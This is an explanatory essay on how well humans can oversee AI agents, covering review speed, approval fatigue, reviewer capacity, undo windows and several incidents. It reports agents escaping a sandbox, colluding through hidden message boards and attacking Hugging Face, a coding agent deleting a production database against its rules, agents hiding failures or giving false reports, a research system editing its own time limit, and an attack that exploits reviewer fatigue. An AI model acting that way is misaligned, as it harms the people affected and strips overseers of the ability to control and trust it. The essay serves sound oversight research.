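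The defender can also object to measuring oversight by overall accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the engineer rejects a good change, she loses some time while the agent revises it, but if she approves a bad one, thousands of customers may get incorrect bills. It therefore makes sense to accept a few more needless rejections under slow review in exchange for catching more errors. By this standard, the fall from 64 to 48 percent in the meal experiment is a real improvement, even though overall accuracy hardly changed.

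#### Reading speed and defects found

Software engineering offers more direct evidence that careful checking takes longer than any driver has to take over. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed records from programmers who reviewed their own work while training in the Personal Software Process. Programmers who read more slowly removed a larger share of the defects, even after the analysis accounted for differences in ability. Those who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code.

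At that speed, a change of 1,000 lines takes at least five hours to read. To read it all in ten minutes, an engineer would have to read 6,000 lines an hour. More time lets her read at the recommended speed, but she can still miss many of the defects, which is a reason to run tests as well.

It is unclear whether the same speed suits code written by an AI agent. The programmers in the 2009 study knew what their code was supposed to do because they had written it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who used coding agents became mentally distant from the code they had to review and struggled to find and fix even simple problems. These reviewers may need to read more slowly because they first have to work out what the agent was trying to do.

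#### Do reviewers use the time?

Slow review helps only if people do the extra checks. The same research found that experienced developers often took shortcuts. They assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests and that an agent would follow its plan. Running tests gives a reviewer new evidence, but treating a pass as proof can become another form of automation bias. Reviewers who do this resemble the test-track drivers who kept their eyes on the obstacle but waited for the car to steer.

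When people see the AI's help seems to matter as much as how long they have. In the meal and essay experiments, people did better when they worked on the problem before getting the AI's help, at least when they had enough time to do so. The engineer could apply this by writing down the totals she expects for a few invoices before she opens the agent's summary, so that she has her own figures to compare with it. A reviewer who starts with the summary doesn't get an independent view by rereading it for an hour.

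None of these experiments found that too much time by itself made people worse at checking AI outputs, whereas the inverted U suggests that it makes drivers worse at taking over. More often, extra time made little difference, which suggests that slow review is more likely to waste time than to do harm.

### When the output lacks the evidence

Some errors can't be seen in the output, as when the agent in the fruit-fly task used one fly to stand for the whole group. Passi and Singh also describe a failure of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research, that nobody could have detected from the final results alone. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When some experiments went over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

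Reviewers may not be able to rely on an agent's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents' reports can conceal failures and that their stated reasoning may not reflect what drove their actions. They also note that people take fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy. A long, well-written report can therefore make a reviewer more confident without giving them anything they can verify.

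To get evidence as direct as a driver's view of the road, the reviewer needs the agent's logs, the original data or a way to run the work again. Without these, more time with the output will not help much. The engineer can still withhold approval until she has them, because the old billing software keeps running.

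## What happens to review time when output grows?

The engineer with the billing software had one change to review and could take as long as she liked. If her firm runs more agents and she still reviews all their work, she has less time for each change, even when none of them is urgent:

time per item = total reviewing time ÷ number of items

Suppose that 50 agents each send 20 approval requests an hour. One reviewer working without a pause would have 3.6 seconds for each of the 1,000 requests. That is close to the 2.72 seconds that drivers took on average in the takeover experiments, but those drivers only had to begin steering or braking. The reviewer has to read the request, understand it and decide within 3.6 seconds, then start on the next one.

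The table shows how many reviewers the same 1,000 requests an hour would need at slower reading speeds.

| Time per request | Requests one person can review in an hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 s | 1,000 | 1 |
| 30 s | 120 | 8.3 |
| 3 min | 20 | 50 |
| 10 min | 6 | 167 |

At 30 seconds per review, the firm would need nine reviewers, who would have about four minutes an hour to spare. At three minutes per review, every agent would need its own reviewer. These figures assume that reviewers do nothing else, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person overseeing an agent is often also its user, who is trying to get a job done at the same time.

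### A queue, more reviewers or less reading

A firm can reduce the number of requests, for example by limiting how fast its agents work. If it doesn't, the requests have to queue, more people have to review them, or reviewers have to read less of each one.

A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request gets through 120 an hour, so the backlog in the example would grow by 880 an hour. After an eight-hour day it would reach 7,040 requests, or almost 59 hours of work. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue cannot exceed 50, but each agent then gets 2.4 answers an hour instead of 20. This queue is safer than a late takeover, but it slows the agents' work, and a reviewer who can see 50 idle agents has a reason to hurry.

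Hiring more reviewers avoids the queue, but they must know the work well enough to judge it. The remaining option is to read less. A reviewer might skim all 1,000 requests, or read 120 properly and approve the other 880 without reading them. In both cases, the firm's records would show 1,000 approvals.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of systems with several agents. The best data on what an organisation does when it has more work to review than its reviewers can handle come from ordinary software development.

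### How one company handled twice the output

Software teams usually propose a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company paid for AI coding tools without setting a spending limit.

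The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably explains only part of the increase. The study's preferred estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46.

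The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and they were also longer.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
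| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

By a rough calculation from these shares, the number of pull requests with a written comment grew by a factor of about 1.7, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers who read the additional code with the same care would probably have found more to comment on, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

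The company also had a queue for a time. As volume rose in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merging. The delay then shrank, mainly because more changes bypassed human review. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the increase, 114 at the peak, and still about 73 in 2026.

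Human review became thinner across the company as output rose, but reviewers do not seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that people were about as likely to review those labelled as AI-written as the others. The AI-written ones also took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging.

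The average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month before the target and about 12,500 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, the careful reading speed from Kemerer and Paulk's study, reading one developer's monthly changes would have taken 26 hours before the target and more than 62 hours in April 2026. Some of those lines need little care, but few companies could spare a colleague for over a third of the working month to read each developer's code.

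### What do flat merge and revert rates show?

The quality measures hardly moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The team interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, because developers would have had to undo many of the unread changes if they had been full of obvious faults.

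The merge rate is a weak measure of code quality because it depends on the reviewers. If they start approving changes without reading them, the rate can stay level while the code gets worse.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after approval. But a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. To look for patches, the team checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the code soon after merging an AI-written change. They opened one within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. They also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they may simply have been busier. The test would miss repairs by a colleague and any fault that took longer than two weeks to surface.

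A steady revert rate can also hide a growing number of faults. The team estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times, so the share of pull requests reverted fell even though the number of reverts grew. An increase in rare faults may not visibly change the rate. If less thorough review let through one more serious fault in every 2,000 changes, a company that merges 10,000 changes a month would have five more serious faults a month, but its revert rate would rise by at most 0.05 percentage points.

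The flat rates may have more favourable explanations. The AI reviewers may catch much of what people used to catch, or developers may have skipped human review mainly for changes that needed little checking. Perhaps human review never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case losing some of it would not change the rate. The data cannot show which of these explanations is right. Revert rates also don't measure whether colleagues still understand one another's code, which is another purpose of code review.

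### Review in public code

Evidence from public repositories is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI use, about the same share as before coding agents came into use. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for it.

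The same analysis found much less review of work by "fleet operators", people who run many agents. The review rate for their work was already only about 50 percent in early 2024 and later fell below 30 percent, or to 40 percent in repositories that stayed active throughout. This is unsurprising, since the people who submit the most work need the most reviewing time from their colleagues.

Two other studies found little visible review of AI-assisted work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61 percent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no outside review or comment on 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI. Some of this code may have had more attention than the records show, because maintainers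 can read a change and merge it without commenting.

### Approval fatigue

Reviewers usually see a pull request after the work is finished, but an approval gate can interrupt them many times while an agent is working. Nearly all the requests are harmless, and people who get enough of them tend to start approving without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges this problem in the company's coding agent, which by default asked for approval before running commands or changing files.

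Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests to run commands. Careful users would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent of the commands were bad, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, though some of those rejections will reflect what the user wanted rather than any danger. Plans come up less often than commands and are probably easier to read.

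An experiment for Anthropic tested more directly whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. At 3.6 seconds per prompt, the reviewer in the earlier example would reach 50 prompts in three minutes.

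Fatigue can explain only part of this result, since about 83 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may well be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which it says blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

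According to the same data, 62 percent of users had already switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that let an agent run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

#### What experienced users do

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5 to about 9 percent.

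Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and the interruptions show that many experienced users still pay some attention. But like Level 2 drivers, they now have to notice problems unprompted. The interruption rate does not measure how many harmful steps they missed, and people also interrupt an agent when they change their minds. The users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

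#### When agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a sensible decision, and a few reports involved both problems. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

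A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains. Unless reviewers open the file, they learn no more about the command's effects by looking at the prompt for ten minutes than for 3.6 seconds. When prompts show only the command, the time required has to include finding out what it will do.

These counts have the same weakness as the Autopilot crash files. People report an agent that wiped a disk, but seldom report reading a prompt and clicking "no", so the 80 cases cannot show how risky automatic approval is. Problems with user review were only one of several causes. Zhong and colleagues found mistakes by the AI model in 168 reports and weaknesses in the software around it in 218. The cases do show that approval gates fail when users switch them off and when users answer prompts they can't assess.

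### Can asking more often make oversight worse?

If people stop reading after too many requests, asking about every action could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. An automated guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity, and then becomes less reliable:

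reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0.2

After 45 reviews, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60 percent chance of catching a dangerous action. After 65 reviews, the chance has fallen to 20 percent, where it stays.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, chosen to include many hard cases. He labeled 83 of them dangerous, meaning that they should require a person's approval first or should never be allowed. He then varied the share of actions that the guard escalated.

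| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through at the best escalation rate, and about 47 get through when the guard escalates everything. Harmless requests use up the reviewer's limited attention, so the reviewer is already tired when some of the dangerous ones arrive.

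This simulation had no human reviewers, and Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. He says that the result follows from that assumption and calls for a study with real people. The result also depends on the guard being better than chance at picking out dangerous actions. If the guard chose at random, escalating everything would catch the most, because even the tired reviewer stops one dangerous action in five.

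Anthropic's testers became less reliable as they reviewed more prompts, which supports the direction of the curve, but their catch rates were much lower. The simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 starts out catching every dangerous action and still catches half after 50 reviews, while the testers' rate fell from about 17 percent to about 5 percent. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor basis for staffing decisions, but a firm still cannot assume that a gate becomes safer each time it adds another kind of action to the approval list.

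An attacker could also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In a second simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions when the guard escalated 88 percent of routine actions. When the guard escalated 26 percent, the attack always failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. These results depend on the same assumed curve.

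### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

People were signing off automated decisions in seconds before AI agents existed. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx flagged tests and treatments that did not match Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

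The 300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Cigna's internal targets in early 2022 allowed about four minutes for a different kind of decision, whether to authorise treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that this was too little time to do a good job. The 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours at four minutes each, or about 60 doctors working full-time for the two months. A former executive who helped create PxDx told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

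Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. When patients sued in California in July 2023, the company defended PxDx as a standard review similar to those of other insurers, according to Healthcare Dive.

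The lawsuit has not established whether Cigna broke the law. In spring 2025, a federal judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but gave the plaintiffs a chance to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He let some plaintiffs pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions had violated federal law on employee benefits and that PxDx is an "algorithm". One of the three remaining named plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Later that month, the two sides were still gathering evidence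 and asked the court for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

If the reporting is accurate, the case counts against Lee's argument that institutions keep careful review because mistakes would hurt them more than the saved time would help. The decisions were not urgent, because the patients had already had their tests. A wrong denial typically cost the patient a few hundred dollars, and former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost the insurer about as much. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal. One who did was a doctor with a $350 bill for a blood test, and an outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

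## When do AI agents act faster than a person can step in?

An AI agent acts faster than a person can step in when its action takes effect within seconds and nobody can undo it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small software company's main database this way. But agents also do harm over days or weeks, when people have plenty of time to stop them but don't know anything is wrong.

### The pace of an agent's run

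Reid and colleagues describe an agent as working in a loop in which it plans a step, acts with one of its tools, observes the result and repeats. Zhong and colleagues note that one session can run to hundreds of these rounds, often only seconds apart.

An agent can also do a great deal in a single round. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the pace was steady, a person who stopped the agent after ten seconds would have lost about 4,800 files and saved the other 43,000. Stepping in late still prevents some of the harm, as it does when a car drifts out of its lane.

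The best record of a long agent run comes from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account, which says it recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, almost 108 hours. The table uses the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and average gaps between actions calculated from those counts.

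| Day | Recovered actions | Average gap between actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 21 s |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 s |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 s |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 s |
| 13 July (to 14:14) | 1,130 | 45 s |

Over the whole attack, the average gap between actions was 22 seconds, about eight times as long as the average driver needs to take over. A person could respond to one action in that time, but would have to do so thousands of times without a break. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each action would need 147 hours to review them all, which is longer than the attack lasted. Some actions also came in bursts, with gaps shorter than the average. The true number of actions was probably higher, since these are only the ones that Hugging Face could recover.

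METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. According to findings quoted by the software developer Willison, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. That averages about one every nine seconds over the seven days from 7 to 13 July.

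Some companies now run far more agents than that. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on one of its internal platforms. If each took one action a minute, the platform would produce 500 actions a second. Spending 30 seconds reading each one would require 15,000 people working at once. Most of those actions will be harmless, and nobody proposes reading them all, but a person who reads a sample will rarely be watching an agent at the moment it does something harmful.

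The length of a run is harder to determine. Reid and colleagues reproduce a METR chart showing that the length of software tasks agents can complete has grown rapidly since late 2024. METR measures a task by how long it takes a human professional, so a "ten-hour task" may take an agent much less than ten hours. An agent can therefore make a working day's worth of decisions during its user's lunch break.

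### Which actions can people undo?

Speed matters less if someone can reverse the action, because they may then have days to review it, even if it took only a second.

| Kind of action | Examples | What undoing it takes | Time left once the agent has acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a file that has a saved earlier version, or deleting something that the system keeps for 48 hours | A command or a click | Until the saved copy expires |
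| Reversible at a cost | Deleting a database that has an old or remote backup, or releasing faulty billing code | Hours or days of work, with some harm in the meantime | As long as a backup exists, but the harm grows |
| Irreversible once issued | Deleting data that has no backup, sending a message, publishing a secret, or paying someone who won't return the money | Nothing can undo it | None |

A person can fully prevent the harm from an irreversible action only by reviewing it beforehand. If an agent sends a mistaken payment and the recipient refuses to return it, it makes no difference whether an overseer notices after two seconds or two days. People can sometimes limit the harm afterward. If an agent publishes a password, the password's owner can change it before anyone uses it, but cannot make readers forget other information published with it.

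In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the harm to files was easy to recover from in 31 percent of cases with a known outcome and took substantial effort to recover from in 29 percent. The other 40 percent were unrecoverable, including 23 percent in which the user lost all of the affected data. These shares probably overstate how often agents' mistakes are permanent, because people seldom report minor ones.

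Whether an action can be undone can also depend on how the agent issues it. Railway, which runs other firms' software and databases, used to keep a storage volume for 48 hours after a customer deleted it through the website. If a program sent the same instruction directly to Railway's systems, the volume was deleted at once and could not be recovered (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account). An overseer who knew only the website could easily have believed that deletions were reversible.

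For actions that people can undo for a limited time, the condition for successful oversight is:

detection delay + response time < undo period

The detection delay is the time between a harmful action and the moment a responsible person learns of it. If a deletion can be undone for 48 hours, someone who learns of it after ten minutes has almost two days to respond. Someone who learns of it after three days would be too late even if the agent had worked at a hundredth of the speed.

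Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of the reports where this could be determined, later in 10 percent, and not at all in 8 percent. The unnoticed cases came from security researchers and typically involved an agent silently leaking passwords or keys. The true share of unnoticed harm is very likely higher, because users can't report harm they never notice.

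Agents often did not help their users notice the problem. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of the reports and gave a false account of what had happened in 11 percent. One agent erased a file and immediately afterward reported that no problems had occurred.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When it ran into a problem with a login credential, it deleted a Railway storage volume that turned out to hold the live customer database.

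In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, says that the deletion took nine seconds and one request, and that Railway asked for no confirmation. The nine-second figure seems to rest on his account alone. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, repeats it. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* says at one point that the deletion "supposedly" took that long. Railway gives no duration in its account but agrees that the deletion ran immediately.

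Nine seconds would give an attentive driver plenty of time to take over, since a driver can brake at any point before a collision. Here, it probably gave nobody a chance to step in, because the agent had already sent its one request when the nine seconds began. To prevent the deletion, someone would have had to stop the request before the agent sent it. Crane and his staff had no reason to be watching for such a request, since the agent was supposed to be working on a test copy.

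Crane noticed the deletion and publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If the 48-hour hold had applied, he would have had more than 47 hours left to restore the volume. Instead, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy because the backups it knew about had disappeared with the volume. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

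The two companies' accounts differ on how much was lost, mainly because Crane wrote while the newer data was still missing. Railway later recovered the database from its own systems, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The deletion was therefore reversible, but only through backups that PocketOS did not know it had. Railway has since extended the 48-hour hold to deletions that programs request.

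When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not asked for. This "confession" is widely discussed, but agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable. It is more informative that the rule against destructive commands was in place before the agent started and did not prevent the deletion.

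### How long did the Hugging Face attack go unnoticed?

OpenAI's agents could do harm over a much longer period, which also gave people much longer to stop them. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed-off environment, but they got out, and some of them broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

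Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The start of the recovered actions comes from Hugging Face's account, and the date it cut off access comes from Dubach. All times are in UTC.

| Time | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet against the rules | An OpenAI team observed cases of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | Caused unusual traffic in OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
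| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded a shared software service, which failed | Found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | No response recorded |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Took the first action that Hugging Face later recovered | No response recorded |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's live systems | No response recorded |
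| 13 July | Copied private code | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Caused unusual activity inside OpenAI | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

Some steps were too quick for anyone to interrupt. On 11 July, three minutes passed between the action that opened Hugging Face's live systems and the moment confidential data came back. A person watching those systems would have had that long to notice the action, understand it and block it. Twenty-six minutes after the data came back, agents had posted working credentials where the others could use them.

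The run as a whole was slow enough for a person to stop. The agents had been on the internet for more than three days before they got into Hugging Face's live systems. If somebody at OpenAI had checked the agents' activity on 8, 9 or 10 July and recognised what they were doing, there would have been time to discuss it and still switch them off before they got in.

The two companies also learned of the attack at different times. Hugging Face cut off access about two days after the agents entered its live systems, but it did not know whose agents they were. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company's first disclosure did not identify the model. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source, but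 it discovered they were its own only after an alert about what agents were doing inside its own network. By then, nine days had passed since they entered the live systems and a week since the last recovered action.

#### Warnings that people did see

The problem went only partly unnoticed, because OpenAI had several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the 27 June alert to agents using an improvised message board, yet decided that the evaluation could continue. The staff had as much time as they wanted and, by OpenAI's later account, much of the relevant evidence. Like the drivers who watched an obstacle and still hit it, they saw the problem but did not recognise what they needed to do about it.

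Information also failed to spread within the company. One team had seen agents using the message board in late May, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or how much it mattered. They treated the software service's failure as a security problem, closed the routes they had found and let testing resume on 7 July. By six minutes past midnight, agents were online again by another route.

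The significance of these warnings was harder to see at the time. No agents were previously known to have attacked another company together without authorisation, and a busy research network produces many alerts that lead nowhere. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The delay therefore arose partly because people didn't look at the warnings and partly because they didn't understand them, and faster alerts would mainly have helped with the first problem.

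#### From the alert to the last shutdown

The alert at 12:03 on 19 July started something like a takeover, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. At 14:43, the agents read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems. At 16:48, one of them created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved the exercise it had originally been given.

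A driver can stop a car with one pedal, but stopping the agents also took many separate actions over several days, even once staff knew what to do. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, the company believed that it had shut down everything running on the family of models responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

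The people reviewing the evidence needed AI to keep up with it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the attack, and the company used AI agents to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events. The outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

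The attack is a poor guide to how ordinary agents behave, because OpenAI had removed safeguards that its products use and the task was to break into computer systems. The main model was also a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The response times are more widely relevant, since they depend on how quickly an organisation with skilled security staff can notice what its agents are doing, understand it and shut them down.

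### Harm that nobody notices

OpenAI took even longer to learn of an earlier incident. On 18 June 2026, its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people. The company learned of this only in August, at least six weeks and possibly more than ten weeks later. Neither the alert of 27 June nor that of 5 July led it to discover the Medicare access.

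PocketOS probably noticed the problem quickly because the software stopped working. People complain when an agent deletes a database, but an agent that copies or reads data may not disturb anyone. Similarly, in OpenAI's timeline, staff were investigating within a day after agents overloaded the shared software service late on 4 July, but agents kept leaving each other messages through the service for weeks.

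This makes speed a bad measure of how hard an agent's action is to oversee safely. PocketOS had no time to prevent a nine-second deletion, but its founder knew about it almost immediately. OpenAI had weeks to discover the Medicare access. A 48-hour undo period would have been long enough for PocketOS. In the Medicare case, it would have expired about six weeks too early, and there was nothing to undo.

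Each failure can also make the other worse. An agent that nobody examines for a week has thousands of opportunities to take an irreversible action, and a person who starts watching on the eighth day may see it happen too late to stop it. In the Hugging Face case, the three minutes on 11 July were dangerous largely because nobody had used the three days before.

### A reviewer who had time

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran a test in which an agent produced malicious code for an open-source project. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes, and a maintainer decides which changes to accept. The maintainer reviewed the agent's code and rejected it.

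The agent may well have written the code in minutes, but the maintainer could take as long as needed to review it, because a proposed change to an open-source project has no effect until someone accepts it. At PocketOS, the deletion went ahead by default. This difference probably mattered more than how fast either agent worked.

This one case is little evidence of how often maintainers catch malicious code, especially when many changes go in with no recorded review. It does show that a fast agent can work with a slow reviewer as long as the agent's output has to wait for the reviewer.

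### What automated pipelines remove

An automated pipeline is a chain of programs in which each one starts as soon as the previous one finishes. Software firms use pipelines to test new code, add it to the shared code and release it to customers. Pipelines existed long before AI agents, and they save a great deal of work. But when people carried results from one step to the next, they also looked at them, even if nobody had asked them to.

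Suppose the firm with the billing software stops requiring its engineer to approve the agent's changes. At four in the afternoon, the agent submits a change that rounds tax incorrectly. The tests pass, and ten minutes later the new code is live. At midnight, the system calculates the month's bills and emails them to 20,000 customers. The first complaint arrives at nine the next morning.

The firm had almost eight hours between release and midnight to restore the old code without consequence. Nobody did, because nobody had a reason to look at the change. At midnight, the error led to 20,000 emails that the firm could not take back. No step was unusually fast, and a person asked to check any one of them might have caught the mistake, but the pipeline had no point where a person would see it.

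A gap of this kind affected PocketOS. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system carried out any properly authorised request from a program, because automated release tools had relied on that behaviour for years. This was reasonable when a person had written the tool and knew what it would delete, because the programmer had in effect done the review in advance. An agent composes its requests as it goes, so nobody has seen them beforehand, and Railway's system could not distinguish the agent's request from one a person had planned.

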